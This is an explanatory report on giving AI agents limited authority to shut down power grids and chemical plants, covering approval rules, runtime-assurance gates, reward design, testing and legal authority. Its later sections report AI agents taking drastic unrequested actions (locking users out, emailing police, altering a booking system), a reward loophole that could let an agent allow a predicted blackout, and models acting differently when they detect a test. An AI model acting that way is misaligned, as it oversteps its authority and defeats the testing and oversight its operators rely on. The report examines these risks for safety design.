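The argument for moving accountability to limits fixed in advance is strong because protective relays already work this way, but it is weaker for AI agents. Yazdinejad and colleagues give the example of a compromised substation that may need isolating within milliseconds. A language model usually takes seconds to respond, so that job needs a relay or another small, fast program. An agent could be useful only in emergencies that are too fast to wait for approval, slow enough for a model to respond to, and too unusual for a written rule to cover.

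The proposed rule for involving people partly brings back the problem of slow human decisions. The system must ask a person, or fall back to reduced authority, when its confidence is too low, when a time limit passes, or when the risk or the effect on outsiders is too high. A fast and severe emergency would exceed the risk limit, so the decision would go to a person who is too slow to make it. That may still be the right choice, since a wrong decision would also do the most harm in such a case.

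They also don't support letting agents switch off power. They would bar automatic changes to protective relays except under emergency authority, and they say current practice prohibits physical switching without human authorisation. The automatic actions they support are mostly on computer networks, such as isolating a segment or blocting traffic. So all three documents favour requiring human approval before an AI agent opens a breaker. They disagree about computer networks, where the Five Eyes agencies would probably count cutting off part of a grid's control network as a high-impact action.

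The Australian Government's standard for its own agencies requires a named person to be accountable for an agent's decisions, but that person can either approve actions or watch and step in. The standard also suggests ways for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

The agencies' advice is weak because it focuses more on the harm an agent can do by acting than on the harm of waiting. ASD's ACSC recommends that an uncertain agent stop and refer the matter to a person. That is a safe default for an agent that pays invoices, but if the agent protects a transformer, stopping could mean the transformer isn't disconnected in time. Even so, requiring human approval seems the right default for physical equipment in late 2026, because relays already handle the fastest emergencies and people can handle the slow ones. Anyone who wants an exception should have to show that relays don't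 already handle the emergency, that people can't respond in time, and that the worst mistake the agent's limits allow is tolerable.

### Why "off" may be unsafe

Operating limits also have to specify how a system stops. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises the three categories of stop in machinery standards. The last column adds a rough equivalent for infrastructure.

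| Category | Power to the moving parts | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut immediately | A relay opens a power line's breaker |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then cut | Staff run a chemical plant down in sequence |
| 2 | Stays on after the machine has stopped | Trading halts, but traders can still enter and cancel orders |

When someone presses the red emergency button on a Universal Robots robot arm, the arm makes a category 1 stop, braking under power before the power goes off. When a person crosses a light beam near the arm, the arm makes a category 2 stop. It stands still with the power on and can resume without anyone resetting it.

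Cutting power immediately can create a new danger. Some machines use a magnet to hold a piece of metal while it spins, and the piece can fly off if the magnet loses power. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, therefore requires that a stop create no additional hazards. This may mean keeping magnets or brakes powered, or shutting parts down in a set order. The standard excludes machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

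The same standard requires that a person be able to press the button without first considering the effects. This makes sense for a lathe, where a needless stop does little harm and someone who hesitates may lose a hand. Nobody can design a whole power grid that way, but designers can get closer by having each available stop shut down only a small part of it, which limits the harm if an agent or a person chooses wrongly.

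In a chemical plant, the order of the steps matters even more. If a reactor holds a mixture that produces heat as it reacts, a safe shutdown closes the feed valves first and keeps the cooling water and stirrer running until the reaction has died down. Cutting all power would stop the cooling while the reaction continued. The right procedure also depends on the stage of the process, since a reactor that is still filling may only need its valves closed.

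Plants usually have several levels of shutdown. Automation Forum's *What are the Emergency shutdown procedures?* describes a top level that begins when detectors find fire or gas in more than one area. This level isolates every process unit and the pipelines, releases the flammable contents, and trips the electrical equipment. Each level triggers the lower levels connected to it.

A stopped plant can still be dangerous. CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes a distillation column in Pascagoula, Mississippi, that had been shut down for five weeks in 2002. About 1,200 gallons of a chemical remained inside, and steam leaking through closed valves heated it until the column exploded, injuring three workers. CSB also cites a 2010 study in which half of process safety incidents at refineries happened during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

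An agent's authority should cover complete shutdown procedures, not individual valves and breakers. The agent would ask to shut down a unit, and the plant's conventional control system would carry out the steps in the right order and keep monitoring temperature and pressure afterward.

### A program that checks every request

An instruction never to disconnect more than 50 megawatts is a weak limit, because the agent may misread it or an attacker may talk the agent into an exception. A separate program should enforce the limit. *Runtime assurance* is the general name for software that checks a controller's commands as a system runs and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones.

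*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) begins with a case from May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a sharp turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft shouted at the student three times to recover. As the third call came, an automatic system calculated that the F-16 was about to hit the ground, levelled its wings and pulled it up, without needing any information about why the pilot was flying so badly.

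The Simplex architecture applies the same idea to complex software. An advanced controller normally runs the system, and a monitor checks whether its commands keep the system safe. If they don't, a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over. Engineers therefore don't have to verify the advanced controller to the same standard, or repeat the verification whenever it changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for systems built on large AI models because verifying such systems completely is not yet possible.

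The check can be very fast. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a Simplex system for a mobile robot in which the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. A language model would take far longer to respond.

For a shutdown agent, the checking program can be a gate between the model and the equipment. The agent sends a request specifying the equipment, the amount and the duration, and the gate compares each item with the operating limits. If all are within the limits, the gate starts the shutdown procedure. Otherwise, it rejects the request and alerts an operator. The existing relays keep working either way.

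Pulling up is almost always safe when an F-16 is about to hit the ground, but refusing a shutdown may not be. The gate can guarantee that the agent never disconnects more than 50 megawatts, but the grid could still fail.

Checking the size of a request isn't always enough either. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between a system that has not yet broken a safety rule and one that can still avoid breaking it. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but it can't stop in time. On the Spanish grid in 2025, disconnecting customers raised a voltage that was already too high. A gate that checked only the number of megawatts would have allowed this, so it should also check the voltage and block the request when there is too little margin. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists the prevention of "automatic or manual control actions which might initiate a hazard"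 among the functions of a plant's control systems.

Each extra check makes the gate harder to verify, and a check that predicts what the grid will do is only as accurate as its model of the grid. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that engineers do not have to prove the backup controller safe in advance if the software checks its commands as they arise. In one case study, these checks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands. Aircraft obey well-understood equations of motion. A grid is harder to model because its behaviour in an emergency also depends on the settings of equipment owned by hundreds of companies.

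No gate of this kind can catch a needless stop that falls within the limits. If an agent mistakes a sensor fault for a fire and asks to disconnect 40 megawatts for ten minutes, the gate can't distinguish that request from a justified one. It also can't catch a missed trip, because no request arrives. The gate may also approve several stops that are harmless individually but together leave operators without the spare lines they need. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar gap in self-driving cars, where most filters check for collisions but not whether a manoeuvre leaves the car able to finish its journey.

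Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. Whoever sets the limits of the agent's shutdown authority should assume that the agent will eventually use all of that authority for no good reason.

### Choosing each limit

The first limit is a list of the only equipment the agent may stop. Yazdinejad and colleagues add a second list of safety-critical controls that the agent may never change, such as protective relays. Both lists need regular updates, because a local power line that supplied only offices last year may now supply a dialysis clinic. ASD's ACSC warns that an attacker can exploit a permission that the system checked only at startup, so the gate should check each request against the current list.

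The limit on the amount should apply to the total disconnected at one time by all agents. Otherwise ten requests for 50 megawatts each would disconnect 500 megawatts. The right amount depends on the rest of the grid, since disconnecting demand raises the frequency. By the earlier formula, losing 50 megawatts of demand on a 50-hertz grid with 10,000 megawatts of running generators and *H* = 4 seconds raises the frequency by about 0.03 hertz per second, which is easy to correct. On an island grid with 500 megawatts of running generators and the same *H*, the frequency rises by about 0.6 hertz per second, and generators might start to disconnect within a few seconds.

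A time limit prevents a stop from continuing just because nobody has reconsidered it, as may have happened at Colonial Pipeline. Yazdinejad and colleagues would have automatic actions expire unless a person renews them. Under the machinery standard, by contrast, an emergency stop lasts until a person resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. That rule suits machinery because someone may have a hand inside a stopped machine, whereas expiry suits power cuts because most customers are safer when the power returns. Restarting a chemical reactor can also be dangerous, so when the time limit ends, a person should decide whether to restart it.

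The gate could require the agent to report a sufficiently high probability of an emergency as evidence. This is a weak check by itself, because the figure comes from the same model that the gate is supposed to restrain. The gate should also read at least one instrument directly, and for larger stops it could require a vote among several agents. However, an emergency may not show up on the chosen instrument, a weakness that fixed rules share. A reasonable compromise is to set the instrument's limit well below the relay's trip threshold, so that the gate blocks the agent only when conditions look clearly normal.

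Limiting the number of stops an agent can trigger in a given period reduces the harm it can do by repeating a mistake. The gate has no way to separate justified stops from needless ones, so it has to count both, and a heatwave could use up the allowance when the agent is most useful. Once the allowance runs out, the agent should need approval for each stop instead of losing its authority altogether. An operator who reviews a stop and finds it justified could restore the allowance.

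The veto window can be longer for large stops than for small ones, and the gate can shorten it when an instrument shows that time is running out. The agent should not be able to shorten the window by declaring an emergency, for the same reason that it should not decide when it needs approval.

The agent should not decide when to restart the system either. If it misread the situation when it ordered the stop, it may misread it again. It could also stop and restart the equipment repeatedly, because the readings look normal while the equipment is stopped and the fault returns when it restarts. The plant rules that Automation Forum describes allow a reset only when every reading that caused the shutdown is back in a safe range. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a stopped plant can meet it before anyone has found the fault.

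People also make mistakes when restarting equipment. *Process Upsets Require Focus* (2024), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, warns that pressure to restart can cut short the search for the cause and tempt staff to "do what fixed it last time". In 2008, a chemical unit in West Virginia exploded while staff were restarting it after a long outage, killing two people. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that nobody had tested and calibrated the equipment first, and that the operators had too little training on the new control system. For hazardous equipment, the person who approves a restart should therefore not be responsible for lost production, and should have evidence that staff have found the cause and inspected the equipment. Applying the same standard to a needless 15-minute power cut would only prolong it.

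### An invented example: 50 megawatts for 15 minutes

Suppose a substation supplies 190 megawatts through one transformer while a second is out of service for repairs. If the oil in the working transformer reaches 105°C, a relay disconnects it and every customer loses power for about four hours, leaving about 760 megawatt-hours undelivered. An agent reads the alarms, maintenance logs and weather forecasts. If it expects the relay to disconnect the transformer, it can ask to disconnect some customers first. This example and its figures are invented.

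| Limit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Equipment | 20 listed local lines, none of which supplies a hospital, waterworks or railway |
| Amount | 50 megawatts disconnected at any one time |
| Duration | 15 minutes, after which power returns unless an operator extends the stop |
| Evidence | The agent puts the chance of a transformer trip at 10% or more, and a thermometer wired to the gate reads above 85°C |
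| Number | Four stops a year without approval |
| Veto window | Two minutes |
| Restart | An operator at any time, or the gate after 15 minutes, but never the agent |

The gate leaves a line disconnected if the line's own relay has tripped or maintenance staff have locked it, since someone could be working on it.

A full stop deprives customers of 12.5 megawatt-hours. If a stop always saved the transformer and harm depended only on the energy lost, the trip threshold would be 12.5/760, or about 1.6%. The owner requires 10% because neither assumption is quite true and the agent's probabilities may be poorly calibrated.

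The agent makes three requests on different days.

| | True alarm | False alarm | Over-limit request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 45 MW for 15 minutes | 40 MW for 15 minutes | 80 MW for an hour |
| Agent's estimate of a trip | 70% | 30% | 90% |
| Oil temperature | 90°C, rising 1°C a minute | 87°C, steady | 90°C, rising 3°C a minute |
| Gate's decision | Allows it | Allows it | Refuses it and alerts an operator |

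In the true alarm, the transformer's cooling pumps have failed and the relay would trip in about 15 minutes. The gate announces the stop, nobody cancels it, and two minutes later the gate disconnects 45 megawatts of load. The oil now heats about half as fast, so it is still below 100°C when the 15 minutes end. By then operators have moved 60 megawatts to a neighbouring substation and restarted a pump, so the transformer can carry the load when the lines reconnect. Customers lose about 11 megawatt-hours instead of 760.

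In the false alarm, the pumps are working, but a technician's test has sent out failure messages. It is a hot day, so the oil is warm enough to pass the gate's check, and the operator is busy with a fault elsewhere. Customers lose 10 megawatt-hours unnecessarily, although every part of the gate worked as designed. On a cool day with the oil at 70°C, the gate would have blocked the shutdown. A better agent might have noticed that the temperature wasn't rising, but the gate has no rule about that. The owner could add one, but the next false alarm might get through in some other way.

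The over-limit request comes during a real emergency, with five minutes left before the relay trips. Many runtime assurance systems change an unsafe command as little as possible, which here would mean disconnecting 50 megawatts instead of 80. That might gain some time, but if 50 megawatts weren't enough to save the transformer, those customers would just lose power a few minutes earlier. So this gate refuses the whole request and shows it to the operator. The agent can ask again for 50 megawatts, but it can't get the other 30 with a second request, because the gate counts the total. If the operator doesn't approve the 80 megawatts in time and a smaller disconnection isn't enough, the limit will have caused a missed trip, and 190 megawatts of load will lose power.

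Raising the limit would prevent that blackout, but would also let the agent do more harm by mistake. Under the present limits, four needless stops a year would deprive customers of at most 50 megawatt-hours, the same average yearly loss as one of these blackouts every 15 years. Allowing each stop to cut 80 megawatts for an hour would raise that maximum to 320 megawatt-hours. Allowing two stops a week at the present size would raise it to 1,300 megawatt-hours, more than the energy lost in one blackout.

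These totals leave out timing. An attacker who controlled the agent could choose the hottest afternoon of the year, when people most need air conditioning, so the owner should estimate the harm of a needless stop at the worst hour, not an average one. CISA and ASD's ACSC would probably still want a person to approve each of these stops. In the true alarm, an operator who wasn't busy elsewhere would have had time to approve the stop.

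## Training and testing an agent to shut down rarely and correctly

A 50-megawatt limit caps the harm from each needless shutdown, but how often an agent requests one depends on its training. Developers often train agents for control tasks by *reinforcement learning*. The agent tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. Shutdowns are hard to teach this way because the right action is almost always to do nothing.

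### How the reward sets the threshold

Suppose again that an emergency is under way in 1 of every 10,000 intervals. If the agent loses one point for every wrong decision, it can be right 99.99% of the time by never tripping, and it gains almost nothing by learning what an emergency looks like. If it loses points only for missed trips, it can get a perfect score by tripping in every interval.

A better reward penalizes each error in proportion to the harm it does. With the earlier figures, the agent would lose 50 points for a needless trip and 1,000 for a missed one. Training then pushes the agent towards the 4.8% trip threshold without anyone programming that number. If both errors carried the same penalty, training would push the threshold to 50%, and the agent would ignore an alarm with a 9% chance of being real.

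The rarity of emergencies also distorts the agent's probability estimates. Developers make emergencies more common in training because there would otherwise be too few to learn from. If emergencies make up half of the training cases but only one in 10,000 cases in service, the agent will greatly overestimate their probability in service. When it estimates a 99% chance of an emergency, its odds of 99 to 1 should be divided by 9,999, which gives a probability of about 1%. An agent that skips this correction would trigger needless shutdowns in many such cases.

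RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, has published a reward that weights errors by how serious they are. The reward, defined in *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward*, is for agents that can warn operators in advance that the grid might not survive the loss of a particular power line. If a simulated attack then disconnects the line, the reward depends on what happens over the next hour.

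| | Blackout follows | Grid survives |
|---|---|---|
| Agent had sent an alert | +2 | −1 |
| Agent had not sent an alert | −10 | +1 |

An alert is worthwhile when 2*p* − (1 − *p*) is greater than −10*p* + (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 1/7 (about 14%). The reward is hard to learn from because it is zero at nearly every step and arrives about an hour after the alert.

The reward function also gives the agent more for predicting a blackout that happens than for correctly staying silent, so an agent could in principle learn to announce a failure and then let it happen. Avoiding the blackout usually brings more total reward, since a blackout ends the simulation and all further rewards, but anyone who designs a reward should look for such loopholes before training starts.

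### Capping the number of needless trips

An owner may find it easier to say how many needless trips are tolerable than to choose a penalty for each one. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the owner can set that number as a cap, *d*, and the agent maximises its expected reward, *R*, while keeping its expected number of needless trips, *N*, at or below *d*. *R* still has to penalise missed trips, because an agent that never trips meets any cap.

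The usual method turns the cap into a penalty. Training maximises the *Lagrangian*

*R* − λ(*N* − *d*)

and adjusts the multiplier λ as it goes. When the agent exceeds the cap, λ rises and needless trips become more expensive. When the agent is below the cap, λ falls, though never below zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a "learned price of constraint violation". If *R* is in millions of dollars and λ settles at 50, the cap has the same effect as adding $50 million to the cost of each needless trip. An owner who finds that figure absurd should change the cap.

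Training of this kind tends to oscillate. Suppose the cap *d* is 0.1 needless trips a year and each round of training changes λ by half of *N* − *d*. An agent that makes 2.1 needless trips a year raises λ by 1. If it then stops tripping altogether, λ falls by only 0.05 a round and takes 20 rounds to return to its old value. Meanwhile, the agent may learn not to trip even in real emergencies. The textbook describes a remedy that also uses the current error and how fast it is changing, as many industrial controllers do.

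Results on simulated grids have been poor. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) tested a constrained agent on a small grid with 14 substations. One version had to keep line overloads under a cap, and another had to avoid any loss of supply. The agent controlled the grid badly and still often broke its limits. Its overloads were worse than those of agents trained without a cap.

A penalty also can't guarantee anything about a single decision. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compared a penalty with a program that overrides unsafe choices. The program allowed no violations by design, while the penalised agent, at its best point in training, had a violation rate of about 8% on a simulated pendulum and 35% on a simulated quadcopter. Both rates were higher by the end of training.

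One problem is that the cap applies to an average, so an agent could meet a nationwide cap by making no needless shutdowns in most districts and several in one. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives every situation its own multiplier, which a second neural network estimates. Ordinary training made these multipliers oscillate severely, so the paper adds another penalty to steady them.

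### Removing actions before the agent chooses

*Action masking* removes forbidden actions from an agent's options before it chooses. Suppose an agent would do nothing with probability 60%, disconnect a district with probability 30% and disconnect a hospital with probability 10%. Masking the hospital disconnection sets its probability to zero and rescales the others to 67% and 33%. An external gate would also block the disconnection, but an agent that trains with the mask also learns what to do within its limits.

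Like the gate, a mask doesn't separate needless trips from justified ones, but it can block action when conditions look normal. Marchesini and colleagues tested such a rule, which made agents do nothing unless some power line was above 95% of its capacity. On the 14-substation grid, one agent kept the power on for 7% of a simulated month without the rule and 86% with it. A better agent improved from 74% to 99%. But on grids with 36 and 118 substations, no agent in the main results lasted even 30% of the month, with or without such a rule.

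So a one-line rule helped these agents far more than the constrained training did. But the rule covers only one kind of trouble, overloaded lines. The Iberian collapse began with high voltage, and a mask based on line loading could have stopped an agent that had noticed the voltage from acting on it.

### The power-network competitions

From 2019 to 2023, RTE and its partners held competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which teams submitted agents to operate a simulated grid. The agents could switch lines, rearrange connections inside substations and adjust generation. A run ended as soon as any customers lost power, so the agents could not cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid. The competitions therefore provide evidence about acting sparingly and warning people in time, but only indirect evidence about shutdowns.

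*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 competition, which attracted more than 300 participants. An agent that did nothing scored 0, and one that completed every week scored at least 80. In one track, a simulated opponent kept disconnecting heavily loaded lines. A team from Baidu won that track with a score of 59.26.

The 2021 edition added a human operator with limited attention, who existed only as a number in the software. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, set these rules:

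| Rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Cost of an alarm | 1 unit of attention |
| Recovery of attention | 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of 3 |
| Valid alarm | Between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, ideally 35 |
| Alarm score with no blackout | 100 |
| Alarm score for a blackout after a valid alarm | Up to 100, cut by a third if the alarm named the wrong region |
| Alarm score for a blackout without a valid alarm | −200 |
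| Final score | 30% alarms, 70% cost of operating the grid |

A needless alarm lost no points directly, but it used up attention that the agent might need later, and an agent with less than one unit left couldn't send an alarm. This avoids having to decide how many points the operator's time is worth.

The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 test weeks. The winner scored 57.45 and gave valid warning of five of its eight blackouts. In the other three, its last alarm came only ten minutes before the blackout, too late to count. The runner-up scored 47.63 and gave valid warning of four. It also ran low on attention more often, with less than one unit left 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner.

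Even the winner sent about 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over a test with eight blackouts. Some of those alarms probably concerned real dangers that passed or that the agent fixed. But an agent that shut something down at every alarm would have caused about ten shutdowns for each blackout.

Marot and colleagues then tried simple alarm rules on two other agents. One rule raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave valid warning in 14 of 24 scenarios for an agent that took no action, but in only 10 for a more skilled agent. Simulating the loss of further lines raised these figures to 21 and 13. A skilled agent avoids the obvious dangers and fails for more obscure reasons, so its failures are harder to predict. Warnings of failure may therefore become less reliable as agents improve.

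In RTE's 2023 competition, agents had to say in advance which line failures they couldn't handle. These alerts counted for 25% of the score, operating the grid for 60%, and using renewable energy for 15%. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), by the French consultancy Artelys, reports that Artelys won with 64.96 points against 64.11. Artelys scored 61.13 for alerts and the runner-up 48.97. The runner-up operated the grid better and used more renewable energy, so it would have won if alerts had not counted.

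The organisers also moved the Artelys agent to a more realistic simulator. Its score, without the alerts, fell from 66.24 to 61.74, and retraining raised it to 63.29. This is a fairly small loss, but all these scores come from simulations.

### Grid and plant agents since 2025

Newer agents can keep the smallest of these grids running for nearly all of a test. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained an agent that simulates sequences of actions before choosing one, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. On the 14-substation grid, it survived an average of 98.43% of a four-week run, compared with 10.5% for an agent that did nothing.

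The simplest reward, based only on whether the grid survived, worked best. With a reward that combined several goals, the agent lasted only about 56% of the run. The agent also learned faster and more steadily when it saw only the load on each line than when it saw everything, so more data may not make a better agent. The survival reward did not penalize needless action. Much of the agent's restraint came from a fixed rule that it search for an action only when a line was close to its limit.

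Language-model agents do different work, such as diagnosing faults and proposing repairs. *Grid-Agent* (2025) found that success at fixing simulated grid problems depended heavily on the model. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find the most dangerous pairs of line failures on a small grid. Each agent could check 80 of the 1,035 pairs and report 20. GPT-5.5 found 30% of the 20 worst pairs on average, with large differences between runs. A simple rule that checked the most heavily loaded lines first found 52%. None of the four language models tried to reduce the danger, although they had a tool for it.

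Newer models may well beat that rule, but an owner should still compare any agent with the best simple rule available, not only with doing nothing.

Experiments on simulated chemical plants come closer to real shutdown decisions. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) used 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which stopped the plant if no agent intervened. With three of the four language models tested, agents whose proposals went through a checking step reduced the number of stops to between five and eight. Avoiding the need for a shutdown in this way is often more useful than ordering one, though in four scenarios no single action could have kept the plant running.

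With the weakest model, the plant stopped in 13 scenarios without a check and in 7 with fixed rules. Having a second language model judge each proposal was worse than no check, with the plant stopping in 15 scenarios.

*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) gives the clearest evidence on restraint. In 5 of 13 scenarios, the disturbance would have settled by itself, so the right decision was to leave the plant alone. The models had instructions to hold back in such cases. They could also use a simulator, which had the plant's exact state and the disturbance, to check what would happen if they did nothing.

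The agents stabilised almost every disturbance that tripped the plant under its simpler controls, but they also intervened in some that would have settled on their own. The simulator's forecasts were exact, so better information would not have prevented these unnecessary interventions. An evaluation that counted only trips would have missed them and rated the agents highly.

Trying to improve an agent's instructions can also shift harm from one place to another. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, had nine models manage a simulated home through a power cut, then used software to rewrite the instructions. For six of the models, the new instructions saved more of the car battery but supplied less power to critical devices. One model met 84% of critical demand before the rewrite and 62% afterwards. Another model, with the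 original instructions, switched off a fridge that the system had labelled as critical.

### Drastic actions that nobody requested

General-purpose language models also have tendencies from their original training that an infrastructure owner didn't choose. A well-known example is the "high-agency behavior" that has its own section in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the company's tests of the model. Willison, a software developer, quotes the main passage from that section.

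Anthropic put the model in scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it access to a command line and told it something like "take initiative". The model often took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or sending bulk emails to journalists and the police. Anthropic advised caution with such instructions.

These scenarios were artificial, and newer models have replaced Claude Opus 4. But a shutdown agent would operate under similar conditions, including tools that can cut people off and instructions that stress urgency. Telling it to protect the grid no matter what would probably cause needless shutdowns. It would be safer to describe the harm from both needless and missed shutdowns.

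Later system cards are broader. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 for honesty, safety when acting as an agent, ability to sabotage work, and awareness of being tested, and found low rates of undesirable behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 assesses high-stakes risks from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Low rates in general tests are reassuring, but an infrastructure owner still needs to know how often the model would shut off a healthy power line.

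Agents have also taken unrequested actions outside tests. ASD (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system without approval so that its user could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone had asked.

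### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an agent makes no needless trips in *n* independent trials. If its true rate of needless trips were *q* per trial, the chance of this result would be (1 − *q*)^*n*. That chance is 5% when *q* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. If the rate were any higher, at least 95% of such tests would have produced a needless trip.

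An owner might accept one needless trip every ten years. An agent that decides every minute makes about 5.26 million decisions in that time, so its error rate must be below 1 in 5.26 million. Demonstrating this requires 15.8 million decisions without a needless trip, which takes 30 years. The test has to last longer if any needless trips occur.

| Needless trips during the test | Years of testing needed to support one per ten years |
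|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 47 |
| 2 | 63 |

If an agent makes no needless shutdowns in 1,000 test cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of needless shutdowns is about 0.3% per decision. At one decision a minute, a rate that high would cause almost 1,600 needless shutdowns a year.

Running the agent at 60 substations for six months would also give 30 years of experience, but all 60 would run the same model in the same season, and one heatwave could affect them all. Consecutive minutes at a single substation are hardly independent either, because a sensor that is faulty one minute is usually still faulty the next. The number of different situations the agent has faced therefore matters more than the number of decisions it has made.

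Consulting the agent less often is a better way to shorten the test. Suppose a fixed rule activates the agent only when an instrument shows something unusual, about 50 times a year. The agent then makes 500 decisions in ten years, so 1,500 varied cases without a needless shutdown would be enough, and a developer could assemble that many. The rule might fail to activate the agent in a real emergency, so the rule needs its own test.

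The same formula applies to missed trips. To support a claim that an agent misses fewer than 5% of emergencies, a developer must show that it missed none in about 60. No single grid has that many emergencies on record.

Changing the model weakens all of this evidence. Strictly, the count restarts at zero with every new version, and a small change to the instructions can matter as much as a new model. An owner should therefore be able to keep one version in service for years, or have a test quick enough to repeat after each change.

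### Replays, simulations and shadow mode

A developer can build up test cases in three main ways.

In a **replay** test, testers feed the agent the recorded data from a past incident, minute by minute, and record when it would have acted. OpenAI has used a similar approach for its own agents, turning failures it had observed into tests. It found that models that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in use.

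Replays need to include many incidents that were resolved without a shutdown, or an agent could pass by shutting the system down every time. Language models were also probably trained on accounts of the August 2003 blackout, so a model that recognises the date and the names of the lines can trigger a shutdown at the right moment without understanding the data. Changing the names, dates and numbers makes this less likely. Replays also can't show what would have happened after a shutdown that nobody triggered at the time.

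Simulation can produce emergencies that are too rare to have a record. If a certain double failure happens once in ten years and an agent misses 30 of 1,000 simulated cases, it should miss a real one about once every 333 years. In the 2021 competition, the simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day at random times. It chose heavily loaded lines more often, so that agents faced plausible failures they couldn't predict.

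The accuracy of the estimate depends on how realistic the simulator is. Mylonas and colleagues used a simulated grid without voltage limits or reactive power, so a collapse like the Iberian one could not occur on it. Marchesini and colleagues warn that their simulator uses synthetic data and doesn't fully reproduce how operators deal with overloaded lines.

In ***shadow mode***, the agent runs on live data, and engineers record its decisions but don't carry them out. This works well for testing how often the agent would trip needlessly, because emergencies are as rare as they will be in service and no customer loses power when the agent is wrong. Since the trip doesn't happen, engineers can usually see afterwards whether the danger was real.

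If the agent asks for a trip and an operator then prevents a blackout by rerouting power, it is unclear whether the request was justified or rerouting was the better choice. Engineers should agree on how to classify such cases before the test begins. They also learn little about missed trips from shadow mode, because a year of live data may contain no emergency.

### When the agent can tell it is a test

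All these methods depend on the agent behaving the same way in a test as in service, as a relay does. A small neural network that reads only line loads cannot detect that it is being tested, although its behaviour may change if the test data differ from the data in service. A language model may detect a test and act more cautiously than it otherwise would. The 3/*n* rule then gives a false sense of safety, because the trials do not represent the agent's behaviour in service.

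An owner can judge how much to worry from a system card that reports how often a model notices it is being tested, but developers can also make tests harder to recognise. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez simulated a power cut through the same messaging system the home's devices used, partly to keep traces of the experiment out of logs the agents could read.

Shadow mode is harder for an agent to recognise than most tests because the data are real, but there is an obvious clue when the agent asks to disconnect a line and the line stays connected. An agent that notices this could learn that its requests have no effect. The test software can hide the clue by ending the session after each request and starting a new one in which the agent has no memory of the last. But then shadow mode can't test how the agent behaves after a trip, such as whether it would ask for another.

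An owner can also compare the agent's behaviour across tests. If it requests a trip on 1 in 1,000 ordinary days in an obvious simulation but 1 in 50 in shadow mode, either the simulator is unrealistic or the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Either way, the owner should trust the higher figure. The owner can't make this comparison for real emergencies until several have happened.

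## Legal authority, records and review after a shutdown

An agent that passes every test would still need legal authority to disconnect anyone. Exchanges, grid operators and network owners each have that authority under different rules. Most of those rules let software act on a fixed formula and leave anything that needs judgement to a person. An AI agent fits neither category well because it is software that exercises judgement.

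### Who may stop each system

A US stock exchange halts trading under its own rules, which it must file with the SEC. One of these rules, the market-wide circuit breaker, requires no judgment, so software can apply it. Exchanges can also halt trading at their discretion, but their rules generally give that decision to officers or staff. To give it to an AI agent, an exchange would have to propose a new rule and defend it in public, and it would struggle to explain in advance when the agent would act.

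Grid operators have the right to disconnect customers and sometimes a duty to do so. NERC's reliability standards, which are binding in the United States, require a transmission operator to keep its part of the grid reliable, by cutting off customers if necessary. The operator must also obey an order from its regional reliability coordinator to disconnect customers, unless doing so would be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible. Penalties for violations can exceed $1 million a day. The people who make these decisions in control rooms must hold a NERC certificate, which an AI agent can't obtain.

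Software may also disconnect customers, as frequency relays do in load shedding. NERC has a separate standard for *remedial action schemes*, which detect predetermined conditions and respond automatically, for example by disconnecting a power station when two particular lines fail. The reliability coordinator must review a scheme before it goes into service and before any change to how it works.

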